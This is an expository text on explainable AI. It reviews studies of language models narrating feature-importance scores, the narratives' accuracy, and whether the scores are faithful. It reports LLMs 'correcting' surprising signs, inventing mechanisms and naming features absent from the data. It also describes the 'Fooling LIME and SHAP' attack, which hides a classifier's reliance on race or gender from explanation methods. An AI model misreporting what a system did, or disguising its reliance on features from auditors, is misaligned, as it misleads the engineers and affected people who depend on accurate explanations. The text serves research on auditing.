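Detailed instructions help language models report the rank of features correctly. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) gave four language models the same data with either a short prompt or a long one that included rules about rank and sign. The models put between 64% and 80% of features in the correct rank with the short prompt, and between 82% and 93% with the long one.

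### Questions about a driving scene

*From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2024) describes a system that answers a passenger's questions about what a car's software has recognised. An image classifier labels a street scene as a type of place, such as "parking lot" or "highway". A second network finds the sky, buildings, cars and other features. The program removes one feature at a time, reruns the classifier and records the new probability of the label. It stores these results in a file with the most likely alternative labels. The language model receives this file along with the passenger's question. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to keep the model from making up facts, and it lets an engineer check each statement against an entry in the file.

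The file also contains an importance score for each feature. If $p_i$ is the probability of the label without feature $i$, and $p_{\max}$ and $p_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest of these probabilities, the score on a scale from 0 to 10 is

$$\text{score}_i = 10 \times \frac{p_{\max} - p_i}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}}$$

In one scene, the classifier gave "parking lot" a probability of 52%. The second column of the table shows the probability after the program removed each feature. The third shows the leave-one-out effect, which is 52 minus the second column.

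| Feature | Probability without it (%) | Leave-one-out effect | Stored score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 17 | 35 | 10 |
| Building | 42 | 10 | 6 |
| Sky | 44 | 8 | 6 |
| Tree | 48 | 4 | 5 |
| Traffic symbol | 52 | 0 | 4 |
| Fence | 52 | 0 | 4 |
| Pavement | 54 | −2 | 4 |
| Pole | 55 | −3 | 3 |
| Pedestrian | 55 | −3 | 4 |
| Driveways | 76 | −24 | 0 |

A feature can score zero on this scale and still have a large effect. Driveways score 0, although they made more difference than anything except cars, because the classifier would have been far more confident in "parking lot" without them. Traffic symbols, which made no difference to the label, score 4. A language model that copied these scores perfectly would present the strongest evidence against "parking lot" as irrelevant. Using the leave-one-out effects instead would have avoided this problem.

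In a sample conversation about this scene, GPT-4 correctly identified the cars and reported the drop to 17%. It added that this was a reason to watch for vehicles moving in and out. The file contains no such advice, but the prompt had asked the model to explain how its answers were relevant to driving. When the user asked how a parking lot differs from an industrial area, the second most likely label, GPT-4 answered that they differ mainly in buildings and poles. The scores for poles are nearly the same, at 3 and 4. The scores for driveways differ more, at 0 and 10, but GPT-4 mentioned driveways last.

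Tekkesinoglu and Kunze tested the system on 42 scenarios. They expected each answer to name the features with scores above 5, put them in order and leave out the rest. GPT-4 named all the expected features in 76% of scenarios and ordered them correctly in 76%, while GPT-3.5 managed 24% and 5%. GPT-3.5 also twice named features that were not in the file. Both models replied that they couldn't answer questions the file didn't cover, such as how many cars there were. But the test didn't check whether the stored scores were right, so an answer about the parking lot that left out driveways would have counted as correct.

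### Checking the text against the table

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues automated this kind of check. A second language model, the extractor, reads the narrative without seeing the scores. For each feature mentioned, it records the rank that the text implies, whether the feature raised or lowered the outcome, and its value if the text gives a number. An ordinary program then compares this record with the original table. For rank, sign and value separately, the accuracy is the share of correct entries:

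$$A = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{j \in M} \mathbb{1}\,[x_j = x_j^*]$$

Here $x_j$ is the extracted entry for feature $j$, $x_j^*$ is the correct one, and $M$ is the set of features for which the extractor found an entry.

In the braking example, speed scored 3.44, the gap −2.03 and the wet road 1.09 compared with the slow queue. Suppose a language model writes: "The car braked hard mainly because it was closing at 10 m/s. The wet road was the next most important reason, and the 20 m gap also added to the braking." The wet road and the gap are in the wrong order, which counts as two errors, so the rank accuracy is 1/3. The gap actually reduced the braking, so the sign accuracy is 2/3. Both numbers in the explanation are correct, and the wet road has no number to check, so the value accuracy is 1.

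This measure, which the researchers call faithfulness, is what we have called text accuracy. It assumes that the table describes the system correctly, and whether the table does so is a separate question, that of attribution faithfulness.

To test the extractor, the researchers shuffled the scores before generating 60 narratives, and the check flagged all 60. It also flagged eight of 60 narratives written by people, and seven of those eight contained errors or ambiguous wording. These results are good, but shuffling four scores usually creates several errors at once, so the shuffling test doesn't show how often the extractor would miss a single wrong sign.

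The four language models then did about as well as the human writers. The models got 82% to 98% of ranks and 96% to almost 100% of signs right, compared with 94% to 97% of ranks and 97% to 98% of signs for people.

The models performed much worse on tables that made no sense. The researchers reversed the order of the features and flipped every sign, so a table might imply that scoring goals hurts a football team's chance of an award. The models kept changing implausible signs back to plausible ones, so 15% to 31% of the signs in their text matched the original, unflipped scores. The figure would have been about 4% if they had copied these tables as reliably as the real ones. In the student data, they most often changed the sign for the number of past failed classes.

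The surprising entries in a feature importance table are often the ones an engineer most needs to see. If a driving policy brakes less when the gap to the vehicle ahead shrinks, the score for that gap will have an unexpected sign, which may be the first evidence of a fault. A language model that "corrects" the sign in its explanation would hide the fault.

### Rewriting until the check passes

Since the check is automatic, a program can also use it to correct the text. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) divides this work among several language-model agents. A writer produces or revises the narrative. An evaluator runs the rank, sign and value check and reports which features have errors, without giving the correct answer. In some versions, a critic looks up the correct answer and tells the writer how to fix the text. The cycle repeats until the check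 finds no errors or the writer has revised the text twice.

They started from 100 narratives about five datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that 30 of these contained at least one error. The table shows how many narratives still had an error after the last revision.

| Agents besides the writer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mistral Medium 3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
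| Evaluator | 3 | 6 | 14 | 21 | 23 |
| Evaluator and critic | 9 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Evaluator and rule-based critic | 8 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Evaluator, critic and style editor | 28 | 25 | 21 | 47 | 28 |
| Evaluator, rule-based critic and style editor | 25 | 24 | 24 | 41 | 35 |

The 90% reduction that the paper highlights, from 30 to 3, is its best result and came from a version without a critic. Claude and GPT-5 could find the right answer in the original table when given the location of the error. The other three models did better with explicit instructions, but such instructions can be wrong. In one narrative, the features were in the correct order, but the phrase "most critically" made the least important one sound like the second most important. The critic's instructions to the writer were to move sentences that were already in the right place and change nothing else, so the error remained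 after every round.

The style editor, which the paper calls a coherence agent, undid most of the improvement. It advised grouping all the positive factors together to make the text flow better, but this broke the ranking. It also sometimes suggested changing a feature's direction to fit common sense.

However, the reduction to 3 needs qualification. The starting narratives came from an older DeepSeek model, and He and Martens chose the worst of four batches to leave room for improvement. The same language model played every role in a given run, so the 3 remaining narratives are those in which Claude still found an error in its own revised text. The study didn't look for errors that the evaluator missed, relying instead on the 2024 validation, in which the extractor had caught every faulty narrative.

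The measurement is also less stable than it appears in the table. When the five models read the same 100 starting narratives, measured rank accuracy ranged from 85% to 92%, depending on the model and the run. Words such as "slightly", "minor" and "modest" have no agreed order, so two careful readers can rank the same features differently. For Claude, some of the apparent errors in the versions with a critic were misreadings of this kind, and after allowing for them, He and Martens consider those versions about as good as the one without a critic. Letting all five models vote on each reading reduced the error count for the best version from 3 to 1. But voting didn't reduce the count for any version based on DeepSeek-V3.2, which was the best reader and was outvoted by weaker ones. More revisions helped little, except for Llama.

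### Explaining 400 unfavourable decisions

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used the same kind of check to compare five language models, without a revision loop. They trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on each of four public datasets: German loan applications from the 1970s, a survey of employees in Saudi Arabia, secondary-school students in Portugal, and law students in the United States. Each random forest predicted the risk of a bad outcome, such as defaulting on a loan or failing the bar exam. A risk above a threshold led to an unfavourable decision: no loan, no promotion, compulsory remedial classes or no place at law school. All of these decisions except the loans were hypothetical.

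The researchers selected 100 unfavourable decisions from each dataset and calculated Shapley values for them. Each language model received the three features with the largest Shapley values, the person's full profile, typical values for people with a favourable decision, and the predicted risk. It had to explain the decision in at most 250 words, without quoting the scores, and suggest what the person should do next. Another model, Grok 4.20, extracted ranks, signs and values from the explanations. In a manual check of 100 extractions, 94 were fully correct.

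The table gives each model's accuracy as a percentage.

| Data | Accuracy of | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Mistral Large | GPT-4o mini | Ministral 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four datasets | Signs | 98.6 | 94.4 | 89.7 | 71.2 | 76.2 |
| All four datasets | Ranks | 92.4 | 90.6 | 80.5 | 72.5 | 72.8 |
| All four datasets | Values | 98.9 | 99.8 | 95.0 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| German loans | Signs | 98.0 | 92.7 | 81.0 | 60.5 | 67.8 |
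| German loans | Ranks | 84.0 | 93.0 | 72.3 | 74.0 | 70.3 |
| German loans | Values | 98.9 | 100 | 90.0 | 96.1 | 91.7 |
| Saudi employees | Signs | 99.3 | 98.0 | 92.3 | 64.0 | 71.7 |
| Saudi employees | Ranks | 96.3 | 81.0 | 85.0 | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| Saudi employees | Values | 99.9 | 100 | 98.0 | 94.6 | 93.0 |
| Students | Signs | 97.7 | 91.7 | 88.0 | 71.0 | 72.1 |
| Students | Ranks | 97.7 | 93.7 | 83.3 | 57.3 | 63.0 |
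| Students | Values | 96.9 | 99.5 | 95.3 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| Law school | Signs | 99.3 | 95.3 | 97.3 | 89.2 | 92.8 |
| Law school | Ranks | 91.7 | 94.7 | 81.3 | 71.3 | 78.3 |
| Law school | Values | 99.8 | 99.7 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 93.7 |

All five models copied at least 90% of the values correctly on every dataset, but they differed far more on signs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got fewer than 2% of the signs wrong and GPT-4o mini got 29% wrong, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The two most expensive models were the most accurate. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from 2025, so newer models may well do better.

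Of all the sign errors, 86% presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two small models made this error with more than half of all favourable features, compared with 3% for Claude. In the loan data, for example, a credit history officially labelled "critical" and the lack of a checking account both sound bad but lower the predicted risk. GPT-4o mini never described features like these correctly, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time.

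Most rank errors are milder than sign errors. In 82% of them, the narrative named the correct three features in the wrong order. The reader still learns which features mattered most, whereas someone who acts on a wrong sign may try to change something that was helping them. For example, short experience counted in favour of all 39 employees with one to five years of experience, but GPT-4o mini's narratives stated the opposite for 37 of them, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment.

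Some false reasons came from the way the researchers selected features. For a third of the students, all three top features pointed towards passing. Their predicted risk was above the threshold only because of the average risk that the Shapley calculation starts from and the smaller scores that the prompt left out. An accurate narrative would have said that the three largest factors all helped the student but were not enough. Mistral Large and Ministral instead described favourable features as problems, and told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". The researchers had asked for reasons behind an unfavourable decision, but the table contained none. An engineer could avoid this by including the largest feature in each direction or by stating how much of the result the selected scores leave unexplained.

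GPT-4o mini also changed some of the facts. For employees with outside job offers, it wrote explanations based on the false claim that they had received few. It did this in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt included the employees' age, gender and health, and in 20 when the prompt left them out.

Particular feature values trigger these errors, so the errors affect some groups more than others. More women than men in the Saudi data had one to five years of experience, so GPT-4o mini got 56% of signs right for women and 73% for men. Relabelling young employees as older made almost no difference to its accuracy, which suggests the error came from their work history rather than their stated age. The study found 19 significant differences in text accuracy between groups or between versions of the prompt, all in the three cheaper models.

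Other differences came from the personal details themselves. The classifiers never used these details, and the prompt made that clear, but GPT-4o mini still mentioned health in 28% of its narratives for students in poor health. Nearly half of its mentions of health claimed that it affected the outcome. The rank and sign checks cover only the top three features, and the value check covers only whether the text states the person's health correctly. A narrative can therefore attribute the outcome to a feature that the classifier never received without losing any accuracy on these checks.

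Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a different mistake in the law school data. It told 38% of non-white applicants, but only 12% of white applicants, that race and gender had played no part in the decision. This was true, but narratives that included it mentioned fewer than half as many of the applicant's other features, because the statement used up part of the 250 words.

### No comparable figures for vehicles

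None of these three studies of text accuracy tested a vehicle or a robot. The 2026 comparison of five models used data on credit, education and employment. The other two used data on credit, education and football results, and He and Martens added data on diabetes and strokes. All three studies come from the University of Antwerp and share most of their method, so they do not independently confirm one another.

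The 42 street scenes that Tekkesinoglu and Kunze used are the closest equivalent, but their classifier identifies places and doesn't control the car. Their scores have no negative values, so it wasn't possible to test signs. The 2025 driving tests by Gyevnár and colleagues measured perceived correctness, not agreement with a table of scores.

The figures for loans may be too high or too low for driving. A language model probably has fewer associations with an angle reading at step 74 than with a "critical" credit history, so it might change fewer signs. However, rankings of disturbances often include errors that helped, such as a sensor error that happened to push the cart the right way. A model that associates sensor errors with failure might list that error among the causes of the failure.

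Longer tables are also harder to narrate accurately. When He and Martens doubled the number of features in each narrative from four to eight, the five models initially ranked only 66% to 78% of them correctly. After two revisions with the rule-based critic, the range was 80% to 97%. A sentence about a failed run may have to summarise dozens of time steps with similar names. A vehicle with a poor connection might also need a small onboard model, and the small models had by far the lowest sign accuracy in the 2026 comparison. An engineer who wants to use such narratives should measure text accuracy on the vehicle's own tables, including some with surprising signs.

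### An accurate narrative with an invented mechanism

Claude Sonnet 4.6's narrative for one loan applicant got full marks for rank, sign and value. The applicant had asked for a 48-month loan and had a low checking account balance, and the predicted risk was 70%. The model named the length of the loan as the most important reason for the refusal and the balance as the second, and wrote that the applicant's credit history had helped.

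It also wrote that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion" and had raised concerns about repayments. Nothing in the table supports this. The Shapley value measures how far the balance moved the predicted risk, but not why. The random forest learned patterns from old loan records and cannot have concerns. The explanation also doesn't fit the rest of the data very well, because having no checking account counts in an applicant's favour.

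The narrative also included advice that a much shorter loan would do most to improve the applicant's chances. This is a prediction about a different application, which a Shapley value doesn't provide. Unlike the claim about the cushion, it is easy to test. An engineer can change the loan term from 48 months to 18, rerun the classifier and see whether the risk falls below the 25% threshold for approval.

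Added reasons like these are sometimes deliberate. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues instructed their models to suggest why each feature might have mattered, because this makes a narrative easier to follow. They call these suggestions assumptions and exclude them from the accuracy check. They tried to score them by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. When they rewrote 47 assumptions by hand to make them unreasonable, the perplexity rose for 42. But it didn't rise consistently for narratives based on the flipped tables, perhaps because the models had made their odd claims sound reasonable. Even a perfect measure of plausibility would have rated the financial cushion explanation as plausible, because it is a sensible belief about borrowers in general.

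The same thing could happen with the braking controller. A language model might write that the car braked hard because it was closing fast on a wet road and the vehicle ahead might have stopped suddenly. The speed and the road would pass the check, but the claim about the vehicle ahead would not be tested. The controller doesn't predict what other drivers will do, so a passenger who believed the explanation would wrongly expect the car to slow early for a vehicle that looked about to stop.

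## Whether a high score shows what the system relied on

Even a perfect copy of the scores misleads if the scores lack attribution faithfulness, that is, if they misdescribe the system. Suppose the gap has the highest score for a moment of hard braking, and an engineer concludes that the policy relied on the gap. That conclusion has three premises:

1. The gap scored highest.
2. Scores track how the policy's output responds to changes in a feature.
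3. Relying on a feature means responding to changes in it.

Anyone who acts on an importance score accepts these premises, at least implicitly, and they often hold. But each fails for some policies and scoring methods, including some very simple policies.

### Which feature scored highest

An engineer who reports that the gap scored highest usually means under one method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the results disagree. They objected when two methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave one of them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales.

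Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One was COMPAS, which contains records of US defendants labelled by their risk of reoffending. For a neural network's predictions on these records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven features in partly reversed orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same position to fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values with a linear fit) gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001.

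These models are small by current standards, but the methods' results differed at least as much for the neural networks as for simple logistic regressions. There is therefore little reason to expect the problem to disappear in larger models.

A gradient and a Shapley value answer different questions, so much of this disagreement may be harmless if engineers choose the method that fits their question. Few seem to do so. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of the responses they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know how to decide.

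Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it appears. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear formula to a model's output on altered inputs, so they can make the same error. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting engineers control how much the methods disagree when they train a model. A model trained this way may be easier to explain, but agreement between methods about it no longer confirms that any of them is right.

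### Whether scores track the output

Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy two of Shapley's axioms, linearity and efficiency (also called completeness). Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that methods with these properties can be useless for some questions about a model.

A controller whose only input is the gap shows why. Completeness requires the gap's score to equal the braking demand at the actual gap minus the demand at the reference gap. The table lists three such controllers, with an actual gap of 20 m and a reference gap of 50 m.

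| Controller | Demand at 19 m | Demand at 20 m | Demand at 50 m | Score for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 3.1 | 3.0 | 6.0 | −3 |

Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the car would brake harder if the gap shrank by a metre. Controller A would brake harder, but controller B, which has a dangerous fault, would brake less. Both score 3, so the engineer can't use the score to tell them apart. Controller C behaves exactly like A around 20 m but has the opposite score because it acts strangely at 50 m.

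The theorem extends this argument to models with many features, under two assumptions. The question has to concern the model's behaviour near the actual input, and the class of possible models has to be rich enough that behaviour near that input doesn't determine behaviour far away. Neural networks easily meet the second assumption. If a yes-or-no rule based on the scores returns yes at least 80% of the time for every model where yes is correct, it also returns yes at least 80% of the time for some model where no is correct. An engineer could do as well by ignoring the scores and answering yes at random 80% of the time.

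This worst-case result shows that scores can fail to beat guessing, not that they do so for every trained policy. An engineer who knows that a controller responds smoothly to the gap can rule out controllers like B and C. The score of 3 does correctly measure how much more the controller brakes at 20 m than at 50 m. Scores therefore track how the output responds when the input moves all the way to the reference value, but they are not evidence about smaller changes or changes in another direction.

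Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing the model on it directly. For the three controllers, that takes one extra evaluation, at 19 m. Broader questions take more evaluations. To check whether the demand ever falls as the gap shrinks, at any speed and on any road surface, an engineer can draw random scenes, shorten the gap in each and look for a drop. With 20,000 scenes, the test takes 40,000 evaluations, one before and one after shortening each gap. This is practical for a policy because each evaluation is a single pass through the network and needs no simulation. If none of the scenes showed a drop, the engineer could conclude with 95% confidence that drops occur in less than about 0.015% of such scenes. The test does not give a general ranking of features.

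*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes a different criticism. It treats the failure of feature scores to capture highly non-linear models as unsurprising, because a list of scores is a linear summary. Its theorems show that even for extremely simple functions, a single group of correlated features is enough to make attribution fail. Vehicles have many such groups, because engineers often install several sensors to measure the same thing.

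### A radar that the policy ignores

Suppose a vehicle has a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Each reports either an obstacle or a clear road. They agree in every recorded scene, and half of the scenes contain an obstacle. The policy ignores the radar. It brakes at 2 m/s² when the lidar reports an obstacle and doesn't brake otherwise. Its average braking is 1 m/s², so in a scene with an obstacle the scores for the two sensors must add up to the extra 1 m/s².

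One way to fill in a missing sensor reading is to infer it from the other sensor, using the correlation between them. Knowing only that the lidar reports an obstacle raises the expected demand from 1 to 2. Knowing only that the radar reports one has the same effect, because the lidar must then be reporting one too. Each sensor therefore adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes last, which gives it a Shapley value of 1/2. The radar is assigned half of the increase in braking demand, although unplugging it would not change the braking.

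The alternative is to fill in the missing sensor with a value drawn from the whole record, regardless of the other sensor's reading. Knowing only the radar reading then leaves the expected demand at 1, because the lidar still reports an obstacle half the time. The lidar scores 1 and the radar scores 0.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an equivalent example to argue for independent filling on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relations on the road, and an engineer can set one input without changing the others. Independent filling measures the effect of setting one input this way. Filling in from correlations also counts the information one sensor carries about the other, so a feature can get a nonzero score even if the policy doesn't use it.

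This can happen even when the sensors don't agree perfectly. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* works through such a case. If the radar matched the lidar in 90% of scenes, filling in from correlations would give the lidar 0.6 and the radar 0.4. Independent filling would still give the lidar 1 and the radar 0.

However, when one sensor is missing, half of the inputs that independent filling uses combine an obstacle on one sensor with a clear road on the other, which never happened in the record. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) explains that correlated features force a model to extrapolate to regions with little or no training data. Researchers still disagree about which option to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues recommend independent filling for almost every use, while Aas, Jullum and Løland reject it for risk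 management because it can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both options create serious problems.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend both independent filling, which describes the model, and filling in from correlations, which describes relationships in the data. They trained a linear model to predict deaths among 25,535 people without giving it their body mass index. Filling in from correlations still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it is correlated with features the model did use, such as waist size. They think this can be useful when a company removes a sensitive feature such as race from a model, because a nonzero score for race can show that other features are standing in for it.

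They also ran a test for each purpose. In the first, they ranked the features behind each loan applicant's predicted risk of default, then set up to ten of the top features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from independent filling. That result was almost certain in advance, because in a linear model the independent score is exactly the change from setting the feature to its average. The second test used gene activity from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Filling in from correlations found more of the 40, because the model relied on some genes and made little use of others that carried similar information.

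The case for independent filling is much stronger when the question is what a policy relied on, and Chen and colleagues also recommend it for explaining the model itself. An engineer who read the scores of 1/2 and 1/2 as reliance might believe that the radar provided a backup, but the vehicle would not brake if the lidar failed.

Two compromises avoid the impossible inputs, but neither shows that the policy ignores the radar. Manifold-restricted Shapley values use independent filling but keep only the combinations that could occur in the data. In this example, the sensors agree in all of those combinations, so the radar would again get half the credit. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes scoring correlated features as a group. The two sensors together correctly score 1 under either way of filling in, but the group score doesn't show which sensor the policy reads.

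### Responses to inputs that never occur

Independent filling makes the second premise more secure but the third easier to doubt, because a policy's response to a change that never happens may not be what people mean by reliance. The table compares four policies that behave identically in every recorded scene. The last two columns show what each policy would do if there were an obstacle ahead and one sensor wrongly reported a clear road.

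| The policy brakes when | Lidar and radar scores, filled in from correlations | Lidar and radar scores, filled in independently | Brakes if the lidar is wrong | Brakes if the radar is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the lidar reports an obstacle | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 | No | Yes |
| the radar reports an obstacle | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 | Yes | No |
| both report an obstacle | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | No | No |
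| either reports an obstacle | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | Yes | Yes |

The first two policies get different independent scores only because they behave differently when the sensors conflict. Someone interested in ordinary driving could reasonably call this behaviour irrelevant, but it is probably the behaviour that matters most for safety, because sensors that agree throughout the record will disagree when one of them breaks.

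Even so, independent scores don't reliably show how a policy handles sensor failures. A policy that needs both sensors to detect the obstacle and a policy that needs only one, whichever it is, both score 1/2 for each sensor. If one sensor misses the obstacle, the first policy fails and the second keeps working. Two direct tests, one for each sensor, would distinguish between all four policies.

Chance may determine which of these policies an engineer gets. If the sensors always agree in the training data, two training runs can produce equally good policies, one that relies on the lidar and one that relies on the radar. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses this observation to prove that a ranking can't be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking that is faithful to each policy has to change between the two runs, while one that stays the same must either be wrong about one of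 the policies or declare a tie, which leaves it incomplete. The paper proposes averaging the scores over many trained models. This gives a stable account of what training tends to produce, but a vehicle runs only one policy, and the average doesn't show which sensor that policy relies on.

A developer can also exploit unrealistic inputs on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) started with classifiers that based every decision on race or gender alone, then altered them to hide this from the two methods. The attack works because LIME and SHAP derive their explanations largely from a classifier's output on altered inputs, which often look different from real cases. The table shows the results for the simplest version of the attack.

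| Data | Sensitive feature lost first place in LIME (% of cases) | Sensitive feature lost first place in SHAP (% of cases) | Decisions that stayed the same after the attack on SHAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 6,172 defendants | 100 | 84 | 91 |
| Crime rates in 1,994 US communities | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | 91 | 85 | 80 |

The evidence is clearer for LIME because the altered classifiers made exactly the same decisions as the originals. The attack on SHAP changed up to a quarter of the decisions, so some of the altered classifiers no longer decided by race or gender alone. In a second version of the attack, the sensitive feature dropped from first place in SHAP's ranking in only 67% of cases for COMPAS and 71% for the crime data.

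The attack matters to anyone who audits a supplier's system, because it proves that a model can rely on a feature that gets a low score. It matters less to an engineer explaining their own policy, who has no motive to deceive themselves. The results are also old, and later work such as *SHLIME* (2025) has tried to defend both methods. The original classifiers decided by race or gender alone, so a much simpler check, comparing their decisions across groups in the real data, would have exposed them.

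### Comparing scores with interventions

The remaining way to test attribution faithfulness is to use the scores to predict how a system will respond to a change, then make the change and check the prediction. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that researchers rarely did this for game-playing agents. They examined 46 claims from 11 papers, all based on saliency maps, which colour each part of the screen by its importance score. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation for the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence.

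Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of this type on agents they had trained to play two Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and agents often open a tunnel through the wall. The tunnel is bright on the saliency map, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should move with the tunnel. The researchers shifted the whole brick pattern sideways. The tunnel became less prominent on the map when they moved it left and more prominent when they moved it right. The general claim about tunnels therefore did not hold, because the map depended heavily on the tunnel's position.

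The other game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's character, so the agent might have been using it to guide its route. The researchers changed the displayed number in four ways, such as resetting it at intervals or replacing it with random values, and ran 50 samples of up to 1,000 time steps. The agent did worse by varying amounts, often because it died early, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

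The third claim, that the agent watches for nearby enemies, was Atrey and colleagues' own impression from looking at the maps. They tested it by moving each of the five enemies closer to the player and further away. The correlations between distance and brightness ranged from −0.06 to 0.04, and none were significant.

It is partly true that the maps were accurate about pixels and people read too much into them. In Amidar, the displayed score did affect the agent, as its brightness on the map suggested, but the map couldn't show how the agent used the number or how badly it would play without it. Importance scores for patches of a screen don't establish a claim about a concept and a strategy, such as "the agent aims at tunnels". Similarly, evidence that "the policy uses the angle reading at this step" doesn't establish that "the policy has learned to anticipate a fall". Atrey and colleagues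 concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Their experiments covered only one training method and two games, and the agents are now old.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied the same kind of test inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, ideally with one meaning each. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to a probe's prediction. They then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how far this shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

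The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and these effects. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Score | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| SHAP, neural network probe | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients, neural network probe | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410* |

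SHAP had some success in identifying which features had large effects, but a correlation of 0.28 means that its ranking accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ranking by effect. SHAP gave no reliable indication of whether a feature made GPT-2 more positive or more negative, and the linear probe's own weights, which required no extra computation, did better. For the neural network probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. They agreed with each other much more than with the results of the interventions, so their agreement did not confirm that they were right.

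The Shapley values for the linear probe were exact, so the experiment doesn't show that SHAP described the probe badly. The interventions measured GPT-2's own output, and the correlations may be weak because GPT-2 uses the features differently from a classifier trained on them afterwards. The marine vehicle's scores had the same weakness, because they explained a decision tree that imitated the vehicle's controller. The GPT-2 results come from a single model, layer and task. When the researchers repeated the analysis with random sets of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

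Averaging caused part of the problem with direction. The SHAP scores in the table are averages over 2,000 sentences. When the researchers examined 100 individual sentences, considering only the features active in each, the linear probe's average scores tended to give the wrong direction, with a correlation of −0.31 with the direction of the effect. Scores computed for each sentence had a correlation of 0.14, which is better but still weak. The difference is another reason not to explain a particular decision with a general ranking.

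Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP scored a feature that had changed above one that hadn't about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, it did so only 52% of the time. GPT-2's preference had shifted in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions, so the removed word had usually mattered, but the scores didn't show which features were responsible. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to stand out.

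## Whether an important disturbance is a cause

In the example of the three gusts, the 9 cm gust has by far the largest Shapley value, so an engineer might report that the vehicle left its lane because of that gust. Even if the replays are exact, the score may not justify the word "because". People use it to make at least four different claims, and not all of them are true of this gust.

### Four claims in one word

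- The gust contributed on average. Its Shapley value of 2/3 measures this.
- The failure needed the gust. Without it, and with everything else the same, the vehicle would have stayed in its lane. Lawyers call this the but-for test.
- The gust was enough for the failure. It would have pushed the vehicle out of its lane in otherwise calm air.
- The gust was an actual cause, in the sense that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl gave to the term. They wanted a definition that still works when the but-for test gives the wrong answer.

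The 9 cm gust alone was enough to make the system fail, but it would have failed without that gust too, because the other two gusts also add up to 9 cm.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls a set of events an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The events and the outcome all happened.
2. Changing the events would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while holding some other facts as they actually were.
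3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

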